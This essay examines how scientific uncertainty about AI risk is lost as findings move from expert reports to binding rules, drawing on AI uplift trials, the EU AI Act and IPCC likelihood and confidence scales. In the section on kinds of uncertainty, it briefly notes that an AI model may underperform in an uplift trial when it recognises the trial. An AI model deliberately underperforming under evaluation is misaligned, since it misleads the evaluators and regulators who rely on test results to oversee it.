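# Keeping scientific uncertainty about AI risk intact when findings become binding policy

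## What happens between a scientific finding and a binding rule

Governments that regulate a hazard usually ask scientists how large it is. Scientists answer with qualifiers, the parts of a finding that limit it: a probability, a range, a grade for the quality of the evidence, the conditions of a test, or an admitted gap. A binding rule is a law, regulation or court order that carries a penalty for breach, and the people it covers need to know whether they are complying. Few qualifiers fit into such a rule. Climate policymakers have dealt with this mismatch for decades. The book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022) describes the separate scales for likelihood and confidence that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses to qualify its findings. Policymakers working on artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same mismatch with less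 experience, and with evidence that goes out of date faster.

Findings about AI risk often reach officials through assessments and capability reports. An assessment is a report for decision-makers in which experts judge the whole body of evidence on a question. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in producing one such assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025, updated 2026) notes.

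In a capability report, the developer of an AI model or an outside evaluator records what that one model could do in tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a small trial that tested whether the developer Reflection's model, Beam, gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection states that the result was not statistically significant, so chance may explain it.

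### One invented finding, followed to the end

The finding below, the model and every document in the table are invented. Suppose a panel of experts concludes that Model M likely, with medium confidence, gives novices substantial help with laboratory procedure X under test conditions Y. The full report defines these terms. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%. "Medium confidence" means the panel had one good trial and a few weaker ones that mostly agreed. "Substantial" means at least twice as many novices succeed. Conditions Y are eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with M's safety filters off and a comparison group that had only the internet.

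| Document | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Full report | Model M likely gives novices substantial help with procedure X under test conditions Y (medium confidence). |
| Summary | Model M likely gives novices substantial help with procedure X (medium confidence). |
| Ministerial brief | Experts consider it likely that Model M gives novices substantial help with procedure X. |
| Draft rule | A developer whose model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous laboratory procedure must submit a safety case before release. |
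| Final rule | A developer may not release a model that scores above 60% on test T until the regulator accepts its safety case. |

The people who write the summary cut the conditions under which a finding holds, because these take a paragraph to explain. But a result can depend heavily on its conditions. Studies of whether AI helps people do biology are an example. Researchers call this help "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines, for safety research, as an increase in human capability that comes from access to AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) measured uplift on biology problems that people solve at a computer, and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*,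 Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, and 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If a summary mentioned only "help with biology", a reader could not tell which study it was based on.

The comparison group is another condition that is easy to lose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared people using the model Fable 5 with people using the older Opus 4.6 in its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had the same narrow task, making one training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If an official shortens this to "Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as fast", most readers will assume a comparison with people working without AI.

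In the next step, the official who briefs the minister drops the confidence grade. The minister still sees "likely" but can't tell whether it is based on one good trial or twenty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in another field. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Butler Review, an independent inquiry, later compared the dossier with the confidential assessments behind it and concluded that the public text omitted or blurred their expressions of uncertainty, although it found no deliberate distortion.

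The lawyer who drafts the rule then removes "likely", which meant a probability of 66% to 100%, because a legal duty must either apply or not. The draft covers every model that gives such help, although the panel studied only M. It also introduces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

During consultation, developers object that they cannot know whether a model gives "substantial help" without running a trial for months. The regulator substitutes a score of 60% on test T, which takes an afternoon. That score is a threshold, the value of a measure at which a legal duty or precaution begins to apply. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites a real threshold in the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). In the invented case, the final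 text omits how well test T predicts what a novice can do at a laboratory bench. There is reason to worry about this omission, since the models in Hong and colleagues' trial came from a generation that already did very well on biology benchmarks.

Careless shortening can also make a hazard look smaller. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval, a statistical range that reflects the limited data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a further analysis, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Citing the same abstract,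 one official could tell a minister that the trial found no significant effect, and another that it found 40% more success.

Sometimes the original research leaves out the uncertainty, before anyone writes a summary. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang et al., 2026) reviewed research on bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time researchers reported results without estimating how much the results might vary.

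### Kinds of uncertainty

Chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, is the spread in outcomes that remains however well people understand the set-up. For example, a language model may answer the same request correctly one time and wrongly another. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. If nobody has tried Model M with trained technicians, nobody knows how much it would help them, but researchers could find out by running a trial.

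Van der Bles and colleagues use a coin to show how ignorance differs from chance. Once someone has tossed the coin and covered it, the result is fixed, and a probability of "one half" describes only the observer's ignorance. They then suppose that a trickster may have supplied a two-headed coin. This raises doubt about the model or test itself, which makes the figure of one half unreliable however carefully it was calculated. In AI, such doubt may also come from the system being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that an AI model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial, and that this might explain a dip in Opus 4.6's results.

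Experts can also disagree about the same data. After the laboratory trial, some argued that it confirmed the importance of hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply, while others argued that the models of mid-2025 were too weak. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent wrong advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. This somewhat favours the second explanation, though it cannot show how many of the misled participants would have failed at the bench anyway. It also makes "mid-2025" one of the most important qualifiers in the title of the trial's paper.

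These categories overlap. Van der Bles and colleagues list measurement faults, limited knowledge, expert disagreement and variation between samples all as sources of epistemic uncertainty. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Recruiting another thousand participants would narrow the interval around a trial's result, but it would not correct for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is in a trial.

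The invented finding carries two grades because there are two kinds of uncertainty. Direct uncertainty concerns the claim itself, while indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the knowledge beneath it. *This Is What We Don't Know*, a paper on risk assessment, pairs direct uncertainty with likelihood and indirect uncertainty with confidence, so "likely" expresses the first and "medium confidence" the second. Assessors can also express some of their ignorance in the probability by giving a range. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who puts the chance of a false answer between 25% and 50% instead of at 40%. This means a false answer is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss.

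### Degrees in science, yes or no in law

A researcher's confidence in a finding can fall from 70% to 60% in a month without forcing a yes-or-no decision, but a duty either applies to a developer or it doesn't. Katz and Sandroni (2021) observe in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* that courts work this way almost everywhere. For example, a case that lies 60% of the way towards being a contract does not get 60% of the treatment. They discuss an American dispute of 1818 over undelivered cotton, in which both sides had a good argument and were $3,000 apart. The parties might well have settled for half, but the court awarded the buyer the full amount.

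Their explanation is that borderline cases have no clear order. A thousand people scattered across Hyde Park and six angry people outside a ministry may both be borderline crowds, but there is no scale for deciding which is more of a crowd. The same is true of "substantial help". One model might help thousands of beginners a little while another helps five of them finish, and it is hard to say which comes closer to "substantial". This argument covers only part of the problem, because it concerns vague concepts. Probabilities do have a clear order, with 70% above 60%, and the law still gives a yes or a no.

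Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, thinks the law could draw lines better. Kolber calls a law "smooth" when a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the legal result, and "bumpy" when a small change sometimes flips the result and sometimes does nothing. The difference matters most when the people drawing a line lack the information to place it well. A slightly misplaced line produces a slightly wrong result under a smooth law, but under a bumpy one it can mean decades in prison or, in the invented case, full duties at a score of 61% and none at 59%. Kolber accepts that some bumpiness is justified because it gives people fair notice, saves the cost of long disputes and limits officials' discretion.

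The EU AI Act turns graded risk into classes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, start from the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Both are matters of degree, but the Act prohibits some systems, imposes requirements on others and leaves the rest alone. Assigning a system to a class requires a calculation, and neither the legislators nor the European Commission has presented a method for it. Companies do much of this work themselves. A provider whose system is on the Act's high-risk list may remove it from that class if the provider judges that it poses no significant risk.

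The choice of what to count can decide a system's risk class. Suppose a chatbot causes harm in one conversation in a million and holds ten million independent conversations a year. The probability of harm is 0.000001 per conversation, but the probability of at least one harm during the year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. Both numbers are correct, and a company that wants a lower risk class will prefer the first. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". They add that a company can report a probability of zero by counting only the harms it has already observed, and that this gives it a reason to collect little data.

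Even with better measurement, someone must still make the political choice of how much risk is tolerable. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), drawing on earlier work by Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, lists setting that level among the tasks every risk-based regulator must perform. Fry also doubts that risk can always be calculated, because for some AI technologies nobody can work out either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome.

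### What "intact" can mean

Keeping uncertainty intact can mean that the text keeps the qualifier, that readers understand it, or that policymakers account for it in their decision. Each can happen without the others.

It is easiest to check whether a qualifier survives in the text, since anyone can compare the brief with the full report and look for "medium confidence". But readers may still misunderstand a qualifier that survives. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link to cancer to be equally good for both. The category reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, and van der Bles and colleagues report considerable public confusion as a result. Specialists have similar difficulties with AI trials. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling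 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), people increasingly cite uplift studies in decisions about releasing and governing models, often without a clear idea of where a study's assumptions stop holding.

A minister may also understand that the evidence is thin and still sign the rule they would have signed if it were solid. It is harder to observe whether a decision responds to uncertainty, but *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) contains a usable test. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the assessor should ask whether the action is justified under each. A requirement to guard Model M against theft might pass, because it makes sense whether M doubles the novices' success or raises it by a tenth, but a permanent ban on M would probably fail. The paper also advises against averaging everything into one risk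 score, because strong results on one point can hide a serious weakness on another.

A decision can respond to uncertainty even if the final text contains no qualifier. The AI Act bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban does not depend on how probable harm is in a given case. Gasiola and colleagues read this as a deliberate choice to put the severity of harm first. In the invented rule, the regulator could have deliberately set the figure low, at 60%, because test T is a poor guide, or could have guessed, and the wording would be the same either way.

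Responding to uncertainty can also mean regulating more. Suppose a duty applied whenever AI at least doubled novices' success in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.4 is below that threshold, but the upper end of their range, 2.62, is above it. Gasiola and colleagues describe regulators who would use the upper end, knowingly overestimating the risk, and others who would use the lower end to avoid needless burdens. Both groups take the range into account, unlike a regulator who copies only the 1.4.

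## Likelihood and confidence in climate assessments

The invented finding about Model M had two grades, "likely" and "medium confidence", because climate scientists report many of their findings that way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces a major assessment about every seven years. Scientists write the chapters, and a smaller group of them drafts the Summary for Policymakers, which far more people read. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors four pages of instructions on uncertainty, and IPCC authors still use its two scales.

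### The two scales

Likelihood expresses a probability in words. Authors can apply it to a single event, such as the collapse of an ocean current this century, or to a quantity falling within a given range. The probability may come from statistics, model runs or a structured survey of experts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | At least 95% |
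| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| More likely than not (optional) | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | At most 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Many of these ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "very likely" and "likely". A drafter who replaces "very likely" with "likely" writes nothing false, but the reader must allow for up to a one-in-three chance that the outcome won't happen, instead of up to one in ten. The edges of the ranges are deliberately fuzzy, so nobody should make much of the difference between 65% and 66%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". The phrase means specifically that the probability is between a third and two thirds.

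Confidence is a rating of the knowledge behind a finding, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Author teams first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then judge the agreement as low, medium or high. Of the nine possible combinations, limited evidence with low agreement gives the lowest confidence, and robust evidence with high agreement gives the highest. No formula converts a combination into a level, and two teams may reasonably assign different levels to the same combination. The levels also have no percentages attached, since the guidance rules out reading confidence as a probability.

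Under the IPCC's convention, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high when a likelihood statement has no confidence grade. In the Model M example, the official who briefed the minister cut "medium confidence" and kept "likely". The cut therefore raised the finding's implied confidence from medium to at least high.

### How author teams choose

For every key finding, the team first judges the evidence and agreement, and explains its judgment in a "traceable account" in the chapter. What it reports next depends on how much scientists know about the quantity in question.

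| What scientists know | What the authors report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or they can't measure the processes behind it | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| An order of magnitude | The same, plus confidence in any assumption that strongly affects the result |
| A range | Likelihood for that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
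| A probability for an event or a set of outcomes | Likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should again be high or very high |

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to give the most informative description that the evidence allows. They prefer a figure of 90–95%, if authors can defend it, to the words "very likely". They also ask for information about improbable outcomes with severe consequences, because risk depends on both probability and severity.

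When one finding depends on another, the team should grade the two separately. For example, scientists may be sure that the loss of an ice sheet would flood coasts but unsure whether that loss will happen. A single grade for both findings would hide one of these judgements.

The guidance also suggests that each author write down an estimate before discussion begins, because people in a meeting tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it.

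### From 2000 to the current cycle

In the IPCC's first two assessments, each chapter team described uncertainty in its own way. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment. For the Fourth, the IPCC (2005) attached odds to the confidence levels, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The working groups still differed in practice. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) records that the physical science group mostly used likelihood, the impacts group combined likelihood with confidence, and the group on cutting emissions used only evidence and agreement.

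In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, published a review of the IPCC that included six recommendations on uncertainty. It asked authors to show how they arrived at their ratings and to reserve numerical probabilities for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. It also objected to using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to vague outcomes. Nobody could check a precise-sounding claim such as an 8 in 10 chance of "serious disruption" without first deciding what counts as serious. The 2010 guidance met this objection by removing the odds from the confidence scale, while keeping numerical probabilities for likelihood.

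The IPCC left the guidance unchanged for the Sixth Assessment, partly so that readers could compare that assessment with the Fifth. The Seventh is now under way, and the IPCC agreed the outlines of its three main reports in February 2025. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a paper for an IPCC workshop in Reading, still cites the 2010 note as the source of the confidence statements. The IPCC has not endorsed the paper, but Jim Skea chairs the IPCC, so the paper is good evidence of current practice.

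The current proposals mostly concern how authors arrive at a grade. Skea and colleagues suggest borrowing from GRADE, a method for rating a body of evidence by checking for biased studies, inconsistent results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates and selective publication. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, would base confidence statements on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for and appraise studies by a fixed procedure.

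The climate literature doubles every five or six years, which makes AI tools attractive to the people who must read it. But Skea and colleagues argue that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings, because these require human judgement. They base this partly on evidence that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident, which is a stronger reason to distrust the models already tested than to rule out later ones.

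### What "3 °C" leaves out

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's surface temperature if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical paper about the two scales, reports the Sixth Assessment's best estimate as 3 °C. The IPCC judged it likely that the true value lies between 2.5 and 4 °C, and very likely that it lies between 2 and 5 °C. The IPCC had high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range, but only medium confidence in the upper end.

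The two ranges are nested, like the terms themselves. The true value has at least a 66% probability of lying between 2.5 and 4 °C and at least a 90% probability of lying between 2 and 5 °C. That leaves up to about a third of the probability outside the narrower range and up to 10% outside the wider one, and the ranges alone don't show how that 10% divides between the two sides. In each range, the upper end is twice as far from the best estimate as the lower end. So the evidence is weakest on the high side, where a surprise would be larger and more harmful.

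A simple calculation shows how much this could matter to someone writing a rule. Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by roughly the same amount, called the climate sensitivity (S, in °C). The pre-industrial concentration was about 280 parts per million, so limiting eventual warming to 2 °C requires keeping the concentration below about 280 × 2^(2/S) parts per million. This calculation ignores other gases and airborne particles, so it is an illustration, not a policy target.

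| Climate sensitivity | Place in the IPCC's statement | Concentration that gives 2 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | Lower end of very likely range | 560 parts per million |
| 2.5 °C | Lower end of likely range | 488 |
| 3 °C | Best estimate | 444 |
| 4 °C | Upper end of likely range | 396 |
| 5 °C | Upper end of very likely range | 369 |

An official given only the figure "3 °C" would calculate a ceiling of 444 parts per million and might conclude that some room remained. At 4 °C, which is still within the likely range, the ceiling is 396, and the atmosphere passed that level in the 2010s. At 2 °C, the ceiling is still decades away. The single number leaves out the uncertainty about whether the limit has already been passed.

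Reporting only a best estimate also takes away policymakers' choice of how cautious to be. *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity* (Romero-Wilcock and Wieners, 2026) uses a simulated economy to compare policymakers who plan for the expected value of climate sensitivity with those who plan for the 99th percentile, as a worst case. Policymakers with only a best estimate could not plan for that worst case. The very likely range would not be enough either, because it doesn't give the 99th percentile.

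The confidence grade carries information that a range cannot. The IPCC's First, Second, Third and Fifth Assessments, from 1990 to 2013, all gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for climate sensitivity. The research behind that range grew a great deal over those 23 years, but only a statement about the evidence could have shown this. The IPCC narrowed the range in 2021, after combining several lines of evidence, including temperature records, traces of ancient climates and the physics of individual processes.

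### How the scales relate

The guidance defines each scale but leaves their relationship unclear, and IPCC authors disagree about it. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, describe two views. Some authors treat the terms as interchangeable, so that "very likely" is roughly "very high confidence" with numbers attached. Others see confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate. On this view, authors can have little confidence in a model that produces a probability of 95%.

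The IPCC's figures for climate sensitivity give two answers to how confident scientists are about values above 5 °C. The IPCC has high confidence that the value is likely to lie between 2.5 and 4 °C. This implies that the probability of a value above 5 °C is at most about 34%, and that conclusion should have the same high confidence. The very likely range implies that the same probability is at most 10%, but there the IPCC has only medium confidence.

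The decision theorists Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill have proposed a way to accept both by attaching confidence to the probability statement instead of the temperature range. A vaguer claim is easier to support, so someone can be fairly confident that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday and very confident that it will arrive this week.

Their model uses sets of probability curves, each of which distributes probability differently over the possible values of climate sensitivity. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* describes their example, in which the authors choose the two curves they find most plausible as the medium-confidence set. One curve puts the chance of a value above 6 °C near zero and the other puts it just under 10%, so the authors report that such a value is "very unlikely (medium confidence)". They then add the three next most plausible curves to form the high-confidence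 set. If one of the new curves gave a 30% chance of a value above 6 °C, the authors would also report "unlikely (high confidence)". The two statements can't conflict because the larger set contains the smaller.

Under Hill's theory of decisions, a decision-maker should demand more confidence when the stakes are higher, and so consult a wider set of curves. Suppose that protecting a structure costs a fifth of what its owner would lose if climate sensitivity exceeded 5 °C. Protection pays for itself if the probability of that is above 20%. Two owners can take account of the uncertainty in the same assessment and still decide differently. For a garden wall, the owner can use the medium-confidence figure of at most 10% and save the money. For a nuclear plant, a cautious owner would use the high-confidence figure of at most 34% and pay for protection.

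This idea is attractive to rule-makers because it ties the size of the precaution to the quality of the evidence, but *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* makes a strong case that the IPCC could not put it into practice. Most published curves for climate sensitivity use only part of the evidence, such as the modern temperature record, so they don't represent what anyone believes given all the evidence. Ranking them would produce numbers without a clear meaning.

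The IPCC could avoid this by ranking only curves that take in all the evidence, but almost none exist. Sherwood and colleagues made one of the first attempts in 2020. They produced a single curve and acknowledged that it depended on one particular starting assumption and didn't allow for "unknown unknowns". Most other climate quantities have been studied far less. Even if such curves were available, the amount of evidence couldn't explain why one belongs in the medium-confidence set and another only in the high-confidence set, because every curve would take in all of it. The IPCC would need some other ranking rule, and nobody has supplied one. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill themselves accept that different author teams would need a common standard for each confidence level.

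These objections count heavily against using the model to produce findings, but less against using it to check whether published findings contradict one another. Findings are consistent if some pair of nested sets could fit them all. A simpler remedy would be to drop the confidence scale, as Katharine Mach and colleagues proposed in 2017, but then a finding with little evidence could look the same as one backed by thirty years of research unless the authors described the evidence in some other way.

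*Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) shows that the IPCC draws the likelihoods on its scale from two kinds of statistics. In classical statistics, a 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value 90% of the time if researchers repeated it many times. In Bayesian statistics, researchers start from prior assumptions, update them with data and calculate the probability that the true value lies in a particular range. The two methods can give similar numbers, but the same percentage means something different in each.

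The IPCC sometimes combines Bayesian and classical estimates in one finding. The Sixth Assessment Report compared three studies to estimate how much warming humans had caused by 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave a 90% range of 0.89 to 1.17 °C, a classical study gave 0.92 to 1.30 °C, and a third gave 0.94 to 1.22 °C. The report used the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three, which was 0.8 to 1.3 °C. It called this range "likely", although each study had given a 90% range and the IPCC's scale allows "very likely" from 90%. The wider range and weaker term were cautious, but the result is not a probability in either the Bayesian or the classical sense.

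Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is best understood as a score for how well a claim fits the evidence, according to the best available method. This lets authors compare studies that use different methods, but makes the practical implications harder to work out. A legislator who treats "at least 66%" as betting odds may be assuming more than the calculation supports.

### How authors use the terms

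Experts who contribute to IPCC reports often interpret likelihood terms differently from the official guidance. Kause and colleagues surveyed experts contributing to the Sixth Assessment cycle online in 2018, asking for the probability range that best matched "likely" and "very unlikely" with either high or medium confidence. For "likely", 50% of the answers fell within the official range when the term was paired with high confidence, and 18% did when it was paired with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%.

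The experts also gave wider ranges when confidence was medium. This need not count against the nested-sets proposal, in which wider ranges go with higher confidence, because the experts were interpreting a phrase that someone else had already chosen, and it is natural to trust "likely" less after reading that the evidence is only moderate. The result does show that many authors let the confidence grade change the probability, although the guidance keeps the two separate. Readers who have never seen the guidance are unlikely to do better.

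In the same survey, 87% of physical scientists said they knew the guidance on confidence well, compared with 64% of social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered that question, so the 87% represents 14 people. Still, such a gap would fit one respondent's complaint that authors who study choices and values have to put their findings into ill-suited language.

The mix of terms in the summaries has changed too. Mach and colleagues compared the Fourth and Fifth Assessments and found more uncertainty terms per report, a growing preference for confidence terms and fewer findings of low certainty in the summaries. These trends continued in the IPCC's three special reports of 2018 and 2019. The summaries of the Fourth Assessment averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms per page, compared with 11.0 in the summary of the report on land and 10.8 in the one on the oceans and ice. Confidence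 terms made up 79.4% of the uncertainty terms in the summary on 1.5 °C of warming, 93.6% in the one on land and 98.5% in the one on the oceans and ice.

Part of the shift probably reflects who wrote the reports. Physical scientists use likelihood terms more than other authors do, and the reports on land and the oceans had few authors with experience in the physical-science group. In the report on 1.5 °C, one chapter had 42% of the authors from that group and 71% of all the likelihood terms. A high share of confidence terms therefore doesn't prove that authors have lost faith in probabilities, but officials are increasingly receiving grades that don't correspond to numbers.

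The chapters' separate statements about evidence and agreement almost disappear in the summaries. The summary on 1.5 °C contained none, and they made up 1.5% and 0.5% of the terms in the other two. Without them, a distinction is lost, because an author could plausibly grade as "medium confidence" both a question that few people have studied ("limited evidence, high agreement") and one that many have studied without settling it ("robust evidence, low agreement"). More research might help with the first, but the second may need a different kind of study.

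Low-confidence findings are often lost in the same way. They are fairly common in the chapters of the report on the oceans and ice but rare in its summary. In interviews, 14 people who had worked on the two 2019 reports gave practical reasons. Summaries have little space, and governments, which must approve the text, want to know what scientists are sure of. One author imagined them objecting, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." The 2010 guidance also limits low-confidence findings to areas of major concern.

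The interviews also showed that the grading can be improvised. Some authors added uncertainty terms only after they knew which findings would reach the chapter's summary. Teams often merged two separately graded findings into one broader claim with a single new grade. One team working on glaciers reported "medium confidence" instead of a likelihood because its models were fairly simple, and an author admitted that they had not done this consistently.

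A regulator who reads only the summary sees a selection that over-represents findings with strong evidence. A hazard may be missing from the summary because the evidence shows that it is small, or because there was too little evidence to include it. The full chapters usually show which reason applies, but ministry staff may not have time to read them.

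## How readers misread likelihood words

Even when a likelihood term reaches readers unchanged, they may attach a different probability to it than the writers intended. Psychologists have tested this by showing people sentences from IPCC reports and asking what probability the authors had in mind. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences, most taken directly from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to give their best estimate, then the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. Most later experiments follow this design.

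One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

A quarter of participants thought that "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, meant less than 70%. When sentences didn't include numbers, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41% when they did. Adding numbers lowered the median reading of "very unlikely", defined as at most 10%, from 33% to 17%, and raised the median for "very likely" from 86% to 90%. Most of these errors are towards the middle of the scale, so readers underestimate the chance of what the IPCC thinks probable and overestimate the chance of what it thinks improbable.

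Budescu's team published a much larger version in 2014, with 25 samples from 24 countries, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. All participants read eight IPCC sentences. Half could consult the IPCC's table, and the other half saw the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readers' estimates leaned towards 50% in every sample.

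| Term | Official range | Estimates in range, table available | Estimates in range, numbers in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |

The two columns average 27% and 40%. These are shares of answers, though Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, described them as shares of people who understood the IPCC correctly. The 27% is close to a result for words alone, because participants opened the table only one time in eight (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). A definition at the front of a report therefore does little to help someone reading page 30.

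The 40% is harder to explain because those participants had the right answer in front of them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that some people may have been unable to suppress their own views about the climate, although they were asked only what the authors meant.

### How much of the pull is noise

Careless answers can pull the average estimate towards 50% even if everyone understands the words. Suppose all readers take "very likely" to mean 95%, but one in five answers at random. Random answers average 50%, so the group's average falls to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. Similarly, the average for "very unlikely" rises from 5% to 14%. Because the scale ends at 0 and 100, answers for extreme words can err much further towards the middle than away from it.

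The data are noisy. In the Illinois experiment, 64% of participants who read the text without numbers put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, for example by giving "likely" a higher probability than "very likely". Adding numbers reduced this to 50%. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) report in *Lost in translation?* that they overheard a participant in a London park deciding to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

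This problem affects medians less than averages. In the example above, the median would stay at 95%. But Budescu and colleagues first averaged each person's answers to the three sentences that shared a term, so their medians still reflect some of the noise. They had also reworded four sentences to get enough low-probability terms, and some became double negatives, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. Someone who answered 5%, 5% and then, after losing track of the negatives, 95% would have an average of 35%. That is close to the surprising median of 33% for "very unlikely". The researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, which counts against this explanation, but the low-probability results still deserve less weight than the others.

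The share of answers in the official range is also a harsh measure, because a reading of 89% for "very likely" counts as a miss, just like a reading of 20%. The official range is only 10 points wide for the two extreme terms and about 33 for the other two, so answers picked at random from 0 to 100% would fall within it about 22% of the time on average. The 27% in the 2014 study is not far above that. Readers generally gave stronger words higher numbers, which shows they weren't guessing, but "only 27% understood" makes their performance sound worse and more precisely measured than it was.

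Random error probably doesn't explain all of the misreading. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of participants in the 2014 study put "very likely" at around 70%. Random errors would scatter answers across the scale instead of clustering them around one wrong value.

### What "likely" means to most people

Another possibility is that the IPCC's definitions are at fault. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) used American respondents' answers to a simpler question from the 2014 survey, which asked what the four words usually mean without a sentence around them. They then looked for the boundaries that best separated the words. One method placed each boundary at the number people were equally likely to associate with either of two neighbouring words. The other used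 each person's lowest, best and highest values for each word to score how well every number fitted it.

The first method gave "likely" a range of 45–65%, and the second gave 40–75%. "Very likely" began at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, well below the IPCC's 90%. Neither method allows the ranges to overlap, so "likely" has to stop where "very likely" starts, and its upper limit can't be compared directly with the IPCC's 100%. The lower limit is more informative, and it suggests that many people use "likely" for something close to an even chance.

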